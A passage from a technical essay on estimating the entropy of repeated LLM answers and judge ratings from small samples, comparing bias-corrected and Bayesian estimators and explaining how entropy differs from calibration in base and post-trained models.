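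*Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* notes that no formula removes the bias for every distribution. The average of any estimate based on n draws is a polynomial in the answer probabilities, but entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial.

### Three corrections applied to the same ratings

The essay's ten ratings were six 4s, two 3s, one 5 and one 2, with a plug-in entropy of 1.57 bits. The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds

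(m − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

where m is the number of different scores in the sample. Here that is 3 / (20 × 0.693), or 0.22 bits, which brings the estimate to 1.79 bits. Arora and colleagues define m as the number of possible scores instead. With five possible scores the correction is 0.29 bits and the estimate 1.86.

Miller–Madow approximates the plug-in estimate's bias well only when there are many draws per category. *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) points out that both estimates need far more draws than categories to be reliable in general.

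The Chao–Shen estimator, which comes from ecology, is designed to account for the missing mass. It starts with the Good–Turing rule, which compares each rating with the other nine. Every 4 and every 3 has a match, but the single 5 and the single 2 do not. Since two of the ten ratings have no match, the estimated probability that the next rating will be a score not yet seen is 0.2. The remaining 0.8 is the coverage, the estimated total probability of the scores that did appear.

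The estimator then multiplies each observed frequency by 0.8 to get an adjusted probability p, and calculates the entropy term −p log₂ p. Finally, it divides each term by the probability that a score with that p would appear at least once in ten draws, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A score with a probability of 0.08 appears in only 57% of samples of ten, so the estimator counts the term for each one that does appear about 1.8 times.

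| Score | Observed frequency | Times 0.8 | Entropy term | Chance of appearing | Corrected term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.508 | 0.999 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.423 | 0.825 | 0.513 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.292 | 0.566 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.292 | 0.566 | 0.515 |

The corrected terms add up to 2.05 bits, almost half a bit more than the plug-in estimate.

Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, take another approach. They pull the observed frequencies towards equality by an amount λ that they calculate from the data:

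λ = (1 − Σ pᵢ²) / ((n − 1) Σ (1/K − pᵢ)²)

where K is the number of possible scores and λ cannot exceed 1. The top of the fraction reflects how noisy the frequencies are, and the bottom how far they are from equal. For the essay, λ is 0.58 / (9 × 0.22), or 0.29. Each new probability is 0.29 times one fifth plus 0.71 times the observed frequency. This gives 0.48 for a 4, 0.20 for a 3, 0.13 each for a 5 and a 2, and 0.06 for a 1, which never appeared. The entropy of these probabilities is 1.97 bits.

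James–Stein uses the fact that the scale has five points, while Chao–Shen does not. This matters when the ratings are spread widely. For example, three 4s, three 3s, two 2s, one 1 and one 5 have a plug-in entropy of 2.17 bits. Miller–Madow raises this to 2.46 and Chao–Shen to 2.60, but the maximum for a five-point scale is 2.32, which is the value James–Stein gives.

Corrections can also make an estimate less stable. If the essay's single 2 had been another 4, the plug-in estimate would have fallen by 0.41 bits, from 1.57 to 1.16, and the Chao–Shen estimate by 0.60 bits, from 2.05 to 1.45. The Chao–Shen estimate would have fallen further because it depends heavily on how many scores appeared exactly once.

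### Bias in comparisons between entropies

A bias shared by all the estimates doesn't cancel out in a comparison if the sample sizes differ. In the earlier example, ten ratings under each of two wordings had an entropy of 1.57 bits within each wording and 1.96 bits when pooled, so the wording appeared to account for 0.39 bits. The pooled estimate comes from twenty ratings, so it is less biased than the other two. The Miller–Madow correction raises the pooled entropy to 2.10 bits and the entropy within each wording to 1.79, which leaves 0.31 bits for the wording.

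Some of that 0.39 would appear even if the wording had no effect. By the same approximation, two sets of ten ratings from one distribution over five scores appear to differ by about 0.14 bits on average.

Arora and colleagues found the same problem in published research on language. They repeated a study of how strongly the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is associated with the adjectives that describe them. For Italian, the association was 20% of its possible maximum with the plug-in estimator and 11% with a better one. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages they tested.

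### Ten identical ratings

If all ten ratings are 4s, the plug-in estimate is 0 bits, and so are the three corrected estimates. The Miller–Madow correction is zero when only one score has appeared. Chao–Shen estimates full coverage because no score appeared exactly once. In James–Stein, λ is 0 because the ratings don't vary.

A judge that has given ten identical ratings could still give a different score. If each rating has a probability q of being something other than a 4, the probability of ten 4s in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.26, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of a different rating is 26%. After three identical ratings, the bound is 63%. For larger samples, it is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of ratings. These bounds assume that the ratings are independent draws under the same settings.

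The bound on q also bounds the entropy. On a five-point scale, the entropy is highest if the remaining probability is split equally among the other four scores.

| Identical ratings | Chance of a different rating, at most | Entropy on a five-point scale, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 2.21 bits |
| 5 | 45% | 1.89 bits |
| 10 | 26% | 1.34 bits |
| 20 | 14% | 0.86 bits |
| 59 | 5% | 0.38 bits |

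Three identical ratings therefore say very little about entropy, since the scale's maximum is 2.32 bits. Ten still allow more than half of that.

For free text, the entropy has no such upper bound, because the missing mass could be spread over any number of rare answers. If a model gives its usual answer 74% of the time and divides the other 26% equally among 1,000 different meanings, the entropy is 3.4 bits, but ten sampled answers would all be the same about one time in twenty.

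### Bayesian estimates and their priors

A Bayesian estimate can be above 0 after ten identical ratings because it starts from a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before any ratings come in. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding α imaginary ratings to the count of every score. The estimate is the average entropy of all the distributions that remain plausible, weighted by how plausible they are. If aᵢ is the count for score i plus α, and A is the sum of the aᵢ, this average is

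ψ(A + 1) − Σ (aᵢ/A) ψ(aᵢ + 1) nats

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the natural logarithm for large values. With ten 4s and α = 1, the aᵢ are 11, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and A is 15. The formula gives 2.741 − 1.904 = 0.837 nats, or 1.21 bits. With α = 0.1, the same ten ratings give 0.21 bits.

Hausser and Strimmer list several standard choices of α that are meant to express ignorance, including 1, 1/2 and 1/K, which is 0.2 on a five-point scale. They report no general agreement about which is best. The formula above gives these entropies, in bits:

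| Imaginary ratings per score (α) | Before any ratings | After ten 4s | After the essay's ten ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 1.46 |
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 1.21 | 1.84 |

After ten identical ratings, the estimate with α = 1 is almost six times the estimate with α = 0.1. An α of 1 adds five imaginary ratings to the ten real ones, four of them for scores the judge never gave. The estimate for the essay's mixed ratings depends less on the prior, though with α = 0.1 or 0.2 it is below even the plug-in value of 1.57.

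A Bayesian estimate from ten identical ratings mostly reflects the researcher's prior assumptions about the judge. That may be reasonable if those assumptions come from evidence, such as many ratings the same judge gave to similar essays. Without such evidence, reporting the estimate under two different priors at least shows how much it depends on the prior.

A poorly chosen prior can make an entropy estimate worse than using no prior. Hausser and Strimmer simulated samples from distributions over 1,000 categories. Setting α to 1/2 or 1 worked very well when the probability was spread fairly evenly, even in small samples, but failed completely when a few categories had nearly all of it. A model's answers to an easy factual question are more like the second case.

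The NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, averages over many values of α instead of choosing one. It weights them so that every level of entropy is about equally likely before seeing the data. In Hausser and Strimmer's simulations, NSB, Chao–Shen and James–Stein were the three most accurate methods, but NSB took about 1,000 times as long as James–Stein. The weighting is still a prior, and someone who knows that a judge rarely changes its score may not consider all levels of entropy equally likely.

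"Bayesian estimate" can also mean the entropy of the smoothed frequencies, which is what Hausser and Strimmer compute. *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* distinguishes this from the average entropy used above. For ten 4s, the entropy of the smoothed frequencies is 1.37 bits with α = 1 and 0.31 with α = 0.1, while the average entropy is 1.21 and 0.21.

### Ten answers compared with a hundred

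Nobody knows the true entropy of a language model's answers, but researchers can compare a small sample with a larger one. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), McCabe, Melamed and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used the semantic entropy of all 100 as the reference and tested how close each estimator came to it with only ten answers.

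They also proposed an estimator they call the hybrid. It follows the Chao–Shen steps but takes the coverage to be the number of meanings seen divided by an estimate of how many exist. For that estimate, it uses the larger of two totals. The first is k/C, where k is the number of meanings seen and C is the Good–Turing coverage, so the essay's four scores and coverage of 0.8 give a total of five. This assumes that unseen meanings are on average as likely as those already seen. If they are rarer, the true total is higher. The second is based on how strongly the answers in each pair entail each other.

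For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared errors were:

| Question set | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (questions with several right answers) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ (life sciences) | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all five models on all four sets. It improved most on BioASQ, where its errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 1.64 to 2.04 for the plug-in estimate. The reference is also a plug-in estimate, so it is probably slightly too low, although the researchers found that later batches of ten answers added little new information.

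The correction was sometimes too large. On three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 12B almost always gave the same answer, but a very rare alternative appeared among the first ten. The hybrid therefore adjusted for many more unseen answers and overestimated the entropy about tenfold.

### Missing mass in SENECA

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the missing mass by finding a self-consistent value. It starts with a guess m, scales the observed frequencies down to sum to 1 − m, and divides m equally among an estimated number of unseen categories. It then calculates how much probability a new sample of the same size would be expected to miss under that distribution, and adjusts m until the two values match.

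For the essay's ratings, with one unseen score, the matching value is about 0.13, compared with 0.2 from Good–Turing. The remaining steps are the same as for Chao–Shen and give 2.03 bits. After ten identical ratings, SENECA also gives 0.

McCabe and Huang tested SENECA and seven other estimators on 72 invented distributions, made up of eight types with nine different numbers of categories, from 2 to 50. They drew ten items from each distribution and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in nats) averaged over the eight types:

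| Estimator | 2 to 10 categories | 20 to 50 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| James–Stein | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| SENECA | 0.28 | 0.52 |

When there were no more categories than draws, the three corrections did about equally well, and James–Stein had the lowest error of all eight estimators on four of the eight types. When categories outnumbered draws, James–Stein was hardly better than the plug-in estimate.

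That failure probably occurred because the estimator was not given the true number of categories. In Hausser and Strimmer's simulations, James–Stein was given the true number, 1,000, and was accurate even with ten draws. McCabe and Huang treated the number as unknown. James–Stein pulls the observed frequencies towards equality, so when all categories are equally likely, applying it to the full set should give almost exactly the right entropy. Its error on such distributions with 20 to 50 categories was 1.35 nats, which suggests that it used only the categories that had appeared in the sample.

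SENECA's advantage over Chao–Shen also depends on the shape of the distribution. With 20 to 50 equally likely categories, SENECA's error was 0.49 nats and Chao–Shen's was 0.73. On the type of distribution most dominated by a few categories, the errors were 0.56 and 0.57. Answers to factual questions often have one dominant meaning, so the smaller difference may be more relevant for language models.

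### Sampling until the estimate is precise enough

Ten draws may be more than one question needs and too few for another. The Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, which detects wrong answers as well as standard semantic entropy with 59% as many replies on average, decides after each answer whether to ask again. It computes the variance of its belief about the entropy and stops once the variance is below a chosen threshold. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its explanation makes the intention clear.)

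The method uses a Dirichlet prior with two additions. The first is a constraint based on token probabilities. If the model has given two differently worded answers with the same meaning, that meaning must be at least as probable as the two answers combined, so the method rules out any distribution that makes it less probable. The second is a prior on the unknown number of meanings for a new question. The researchers built it by counting the meanings that appeared in 100 answers to each of 200 training questions.

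On TriviaQA, with a fixed number of answers per question, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was:

| Model | Estimator | 1 answer | 2 answers | 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Bayesian | 0.688 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Llama 2 7B | Plug-in | 0.500 | 0.670 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bayesian | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Plug-in | 0.500 | 0.699 | 0.775 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Bayesian | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.691 |
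| Mistral Small 24B | Plug-in | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.688 |

The plug-in entropy of a single answer is always 0, so it cannot rank questions. The Bayesian method can, because it uses the answer's probability, and a probability close to 1 leaves little for other answers. By five answers, its advantage over the plug-in estimate was small, especially for Mistral. When an AI judge's token probabilities are unavailable, the method loses this information and depends more on its prior.

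The stopping rule also depends on the prior. After ten identical ratings on a five-point scale, the standard deviation of the belief about entropy is 0.34 bits with α = 1 and 0.24 bits with α = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3 bits, sampling would therefore stop if α = 0.1 but continue if α = 1.

Stopping early can also distort comparisons between items if the final estimate uses the plug-in method. An item with three ratings will tend to look more consistent than one with ten because the bias is larger in smaller samples.

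### Why a better estimate may not detect errors better

AUROC depends only on ranking, so a correction that raises every entropy without changing the order does not affect AUROC, even if it makes the estimates much more accurate.

Corrections sometimes change how questions rank by entropy. Suppose one question gets two answers five times each, and another gets one answer eight times and two others once each. The plug-in entropies are 1.00 and 0.92 bits, so the first question ranks as more uncertain. The Chao–Shen estimates are 1.00 and 1.44 bits, which reverses the ranking. The reversal improves detection of wrong answers only if questions with a few stray answers are wrong more often than evenly split ones.

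McCabe and Huang tested this on six question sets, using five models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. James–Stein, Chao–Shen, SENECA and two other corrected estimators all had a slightly higher average AUROC than standard semantic entropy. Their averages differed by at most 0.00055, even though the estimators had differed greatly in accuracy on the invented distributions.

McCabe and colleagues had similar results when they ranked eleven methods for detecting wrong answers. Chao–Shen had been clearly more accurate than the plug-in estimate at estimating entropy, but both were in the same group, between seventh and eleventh place. The hybrid entropy ranked fourth or fifth. Two estimates of how many meanings the model could produce did at least as well as any estimate of entropy. One explanation is that whether a third or fourth answer exists matters more for detecting errors than its exact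 probability.

When all ten answers to a question agree, the counts are the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so an estimator based on counts alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Most such estimators give all these questions an entropy of 0, and a Bayesian one gives them all the same positive value.

### Choosing an estimator for ratings or free text

McCabe and Huang suggest James–Stein when there are known to be no more categories than draws, and describe such knowledge as unusual. It is normal for rating scales, such as when someone collects ten ratings on a five-point scale. James–Stein is a good default for these scales because it is simple, uses the number of possible scores and cannot exceed the maximum entropy. The calculation should include all five scores, even those that never appeared. Including only the four observed scores lowers the estimate for the essay from 1.97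 to 1.83 bits.

A Dirichlet estimate also suits a short scale if there is evidence for the prior. Miller–Madow is the easiest to calculate by hand but needs a cap at log₂ K. If all the ratings are identical, the upper bound in the earlier table is more informative than any of these estimates.

Entropy is harder to estimate on a 100-point scale because the number of categories, though known, is far larger than the number of draws. The James–Stein estimator would spread some probability over all 100 scores, including many that the judge might never use. A judge that only gives multiples of five, for example, uses 20 categories. It may be better to group the scores into a few bands before calculating entropy, or to report the standard deviation instead.

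The number of possible meanings in free text is unknown, so an estimator has to use the sample to infer the total probability of meanings that don't appear in it. Chao–Shen, the hybrid and SENECA all do this, and Chao–Shen requires the least software. The Bayesian method is an alternative when token probabilities and a set of similar training questions are available.

The Chao–Shen formula is undefined when all ten answers have different meanings, because each meaning then appears exactly once and the estimated coverage is 0. Arora and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to calculate coverage as if only nine meanings had appeared once. The estimate is then 6.95 bits, equivalent to about 120 equally likely meanings, compared with a plug-in value of 3.32 bits. The higher figure comes almost entirely from that convention, so it is safer to report only that all ten answers differed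 in meaning.

Grouping errors can also outweigh the estimator's bias. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing, but the software puts one of them in a separate group. The true entropy may be 0, but the plug-in estimate is 0.47 bits. Chao–Shen raises it to 0.76 because it uses answers that appear only once to estimate how many meanings remain unseen. McCabe and colleagues warn that such errors can make the final estimate too high even though the plug-in formula tends to make it too low. It is therefore worth checking the answers that appear only once before applying a correction.

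### What to report

The counts are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can compute any estimate from them. For ratings, these are the number of times each score appeared, including zero for scores that never did. For free text, they are the size of each group, published with the rule that formed the groups. Every entropy figure should come with the number of draws and the temperature, as well as the stopping rule if the number of draws varied between items.

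A report also needs to name the estimator, since the entropy of the essay's ten ratings can be anywhere from 1.46 to 2.05 bits depending on the method. It needs to state the prior for a Bayesian estimate, and the assumed number of categories for a James–Stein estimate. Including the plug-in value as well lets readers compare the result with older studies.

An interval shows how much the estimate could change with more data. A common way to compute one is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed ratings. It can never produce a score that did not appear, so ten identical ratings give an interval from 0 to 0. A Dirichlet prior avoids this. The researcher adds α to the count of every possible score, draws several thousand sets of probabilities from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, calculates the entropy of each set and reports the range of the middle 95%.

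For the essay, a short report might read: "In ten draws at temperature 1, scores 1 to 5 appeared 0, 1, 2, 6 and 1 times. The James–Stein estimate of entropy, assuming five categories, is 1.97 bits, and the plug-in estimate is 1.57 bits." The report could also give a Bayesian estimate with α = 1, which is 1.84 bits with a standard deviation of 0.23. For ten identical ratings, it could give a plug-in entropy of 0 and a 95% upper bound of 1.34 bits.

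## How entropy differs from calibration

Entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question vary. Even an exact entropy value is not the probability that an answer is right. Computing entropy requires no answer key, but checking calibration does, because calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy across a set of questions. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions on which it is 70% confident, about 90% of those on which it is 90% confident, and so on.

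### Confidence and the reliability diagram

With repeated answers, the usual measure of confidence is the share of the most common answer. If seven of ten replies name John Astin, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty as a property of the question and confidence as a property of one answer to it. If nine replies in ten name John Astin and one names Ted Cassidy, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, but a user who sees only the Ted Cassidy reply has an answer with 10% confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and suggests using confidence to decide whether to accept a particular answer, and uncertainty to decide whether the model should abstain or look something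 up.

The top answer's share, taken here as the confidence, determines the entropy when a question has two options, but not when it has more. If the top answer has a share of 50% and one other answer has the rest, the entropy is 1 bit. If five other answers have 10% each, the entropy is 2.16 bits, although the confidence is still 50%. An entropy of 1 bit can also occur with a confidence of 77%, if two other answers split the rest equally.

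To draw a reliability diagram, researchers group questions by confidence and plot the share of right answers in each group against the group's confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident, and points above it mean it is underconfident.

Small samples can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is evenly split between a right and a wrong answer on every question. Its true confidence is 50%, and the more common answer in a sample is right half the time. But that answer's average share of the sample is 75% with three draws, 62% with ten and 56% with fifty, because random variation usually gives one answer more than half the draws. With ten draws, the model therefore appears overconfident by 12 points. This may partly explain a result in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model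 Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026). Increasing the number of answers per question from 5 to 25 improved calibration, with most of the gain by about ten answers, but hardly changed AUROC.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a reliability diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each group:

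ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of questions in group b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (c − y)² over all questions, where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures, and a model that is 50% confident in everything gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Four imaginary models show how these measures differ from entropy and from AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one. Each model answers 100 two-option questions, and its most common answer is right on 60 of them.

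- The unanimous model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question.
- The 60/40 model splits its answers 60/40 on every question.
- The selective model is unanimous and right on 20 questions and evenly split on the other 80, where a random choice between the two answers is right 40 times.
- The 90/80 model gives the right answer 90% of the time on 60 questions, and the wrong answer 80% of the time on the other 40.

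| Model | Entropy (bits) | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 60/40 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Selective | 0 on 20 questions, 1 on 80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 90/80 | 0.47 on 60 questions, 0.72 on 40 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The unanimous model has the lowest entropy and the worst calibration, since it is 100% confident and 60% right. The 60/40 model is perfectly calibrated and has nearly the highest possible entropy, but its entropy is the same for every question, so it can't be used to find the errors. The selective model is also calibrated, and users can use its entropy to identify 20 unanimous answers they can trust. In the 90/80 model, every wrong answer has higher entropy than every right one, but the model is poorly calibrated, since someone who trusted its confidence would expect 32 of its 40 wrong answers to be right.

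The Brier score combines both properties. For a model with overall accuracy a, it equals a(1 − a), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating questions by how accurately the model answers them. All four models have an a(1 − a) of 0.24. The unanimous model has a penalty of 0.16 and no credit, and the selective model has no penalty and a credit of 0.04. The 90/80 model has the largest possible credit, 0.24, but its penalty is 0.26.

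Calibration error also depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. If one group covers all confidences from 80% to 90%, the 90/80 model has an average confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 60%. Its calibration error falls from 0.38 to 0.26 with no change in its answers, because underconfidence on some questions partly cancels overconfidence on others.

Real models can resemble the 60/40 model. Lamb and colleagues tested three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found them already well calibrated on SQuAD questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. But the semantic entropy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on those questions at a temperature of 1. On TriviaQA the models were poorly calibrated, yet the same measure had an AUROC of 0.77. A good AUROC for semantic entropy is therefore weak evidence of calibration, and researchers have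 mostly tested only the AUROC. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a review of uncertainty methods, lists semantic entropy among those evaluated by ranking alone.

### Measuring calibration over meanings

The largest test of whether repeated answers are calibrated is reported in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025). It compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with post-trained models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. It covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models were open ones from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

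The question sets were TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). The researchers asked for answers in three styles: a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. Every prompt included five solved examples in the desired style.

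For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. For mathematics questions, software could usually extract the final answers and compare them directly. For the other questions, a language model shortened each response to its core answer and judged which answers were equivalent. The researchers used the share of responses in the largest group as the confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They then computed a smoothed version of the calibration error, which averages over neighbouring confidence values instead of sorting questions into fixed ranges of confidence.

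This procedure uses the same grouped answers as discrete semantic entropy, but keeps only the share of answers in the largest group. A model can be calibrated in this sense even if the probabilities of its less common answers are badly wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration of the full distribution is too strong a property to expect in general.

### Why text prediction might produce calibration

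Nobody trains base models to have accurate confidence in the meaning of their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that such confidence arises anyway, because a miscalibrated model could easily be improved at predicting text.

Training penalises a model by −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct text. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, counting all wordings together, but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1, lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the average penalty by 0.033 bits per question. If training has already found all such simple improvements, no gap of this kind between confidence and accuracy remains.

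Correcting a model's confidence reduces its expected log loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Correcting a confidence of 65% to 60% reduces the loss by only 0.008 bits, so removing small errors in training lowers the loss much less than removing large ones.

The full argument has three steps, and only one has a complete proof:

1. **Calibration means that no such correction would help.** Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence could lower its average penalty. They also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated.
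2. **Training finds the corrections that are easy to learn.** This is an assumption. Earlier theoretical work proves a related but weaker result, that minimising the penalty over a family of slightly larger networks removes any improvement a small network could make.
3. **The corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers.** The researchers prove that a simple calculation can carry out the correction, given the right inputs. They do not prove that training will discover it.

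The third step is difficult because a model writes one token at a time, while the correction applies to complete answers. Let g be the probability that the response will end in the top answer if the model writes a particular token next. To multiply the top answer's probability by a factor r, the model must multiply that token's probability by

1 + (r − 1) × g

and then rescale. With r = 0.64, a token that guarantees the top answer has its probability multiplied by 0.64, and a token that rules it out keeps its original weight. A token that leaves the chance at one half gets a factor of 0.82. The model therefore needs an estimate of g from the first token onwards. It does not need to identify the right answer, only to predict which answers it is likely to give.

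A model can easily predict its answer to "What is the capital of France?", but for a problem that takes a page of working, it usually cannot predict its final answer before doing the work. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but gives no reason to expect calibration when they reason step by step. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of penalising surprise.

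The researchers tested the link between calibration and self-prediction on GSM8K. For each of five Qwen 2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the answers the model would give in each style. They measured the add-on's error as its average log loss on the model's answers minus the model's semantic entropy, which is the lowest average loss possible. Where this error was small, the model was well calibrated. The largest errors came from step-by-step reasoning and from the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and those cases also had high calibration errors. These results support the theory, but they cover only 15 cases from one model family and don't rule out other explanations, such as a direct effect of task difficulty.

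### The measured errors

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate models had no better calibration than less accurate ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. The calibration errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct show the pattern in an extreme form:

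| Model and answer style | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, step by step | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives nearly the same answer every time and is right on about 5% of questions or fewer. Such accuracy is suspiciously low for a model with 14 billion parameters. Some models, especially Qwen ones, reasoned at length even when told to reply in a single word, and the researchers excluded those responses, so the error may partly reflect how the models handled the instruction. Other families had much smaller errors, such as Mistral Small 24B, whose six errors on the same questions ranged from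 0.026 to 0.262.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses. If 60% of responses reach the right answer and the rest make scattered mistakes, the confidence is 60% even though the most common answer is right nearly every time. The high entropy then reflects mistakes in individual responses, which a majority vote corrects. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, another set of mathematics problems.

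A comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B helps isolate the effect of training. The first was the base model, and the second had learned to imitate example responses, which still penalises surprise. The third was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which favours responses that raters prefer. Only this third version was significantly miscalibrated when answering in sentences. The result fits the theory, but it comes from a single family of models. In the first version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, while their ICLR 2026 abstract refers more broadly to instruction-tuning procedures.

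The chat format is another possible cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of post-training. The Apple comparison has the same problem, because post-trained models received the questions as a chat and base models received plain text. This is less of a problem for the Mistral result, because the imitation and preference versions are both chat models.

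The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the model's training text and that the right answers are the ones such text would give. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where ordinary text often gives the wrong answer.

### Evidence from 2026

Later work supports the difference between base and post-trained models, at least for multiple-choice questions. *SupportCal* (2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the loss of calibration to training that scores answers only as right or wrong, which gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to prevent this loss during training by combining the reward for a correct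 answer with a measure of how closely that answer agrees in meaning with the model's other answers. This changes the answer distribution itself, whereas most earlier methods trained the model to state its confidence in words.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports more favourable results for post-trained models. It tested four measures of confidence on 20 models and found that calibration over meanings persisted in complex reasoning tasks. Agreement between repeated answers was reliable, while token probabilities were largely uninformative because instruction tuning had pushed them towards 0 or 1. The models differed most by provider, which suggests that how each company trains its models matters, although the study could not test individual training stages. Some of its tasks were multiple-choice, unlike those in the Apple study, which may explain part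 of the disagreement. The results are also compatible with the Apple theory, in which post-training and reasoning remove the reason to expect calibration but do not rule it out.

The share of a model's answers that agree can help predict whether an answer is correct without being the probability that it is correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes this point, and found that the share tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of models and question sets. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found a positive correlation in all twelve of its combinations, but none was above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 48% of the answers that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave at least 80% of the time were wrong. GPT-4.1 also had the worst calibration error and Brier score of the models compared on GPQA.

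### Turning an entropy value into a probability

Rescaling entropy does not make it a probability of being right. *BaseCal* (2026) rescales semantic entropy to a range from 0 to 1 to compute its calibration error. This is convenient for comparing methods but can mislead. The imaginary 60/40 model has an entropy of 0.97 bits out of a possible 1. If 1 minus this value is treated as confidence, the model appears 3% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is then 0.57, even though the shares of its answers are perfectly calibrated.

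A proper conversion requires questions with known answers. Suppose someone has 200 of them, samples ten answers to each, and counts how often the most common answer is right at each level of entropy:

| Entropy | Questions | Right | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Above 0 and up to 1 bit | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| More than 1 bit | 50 | 15 | 30% |

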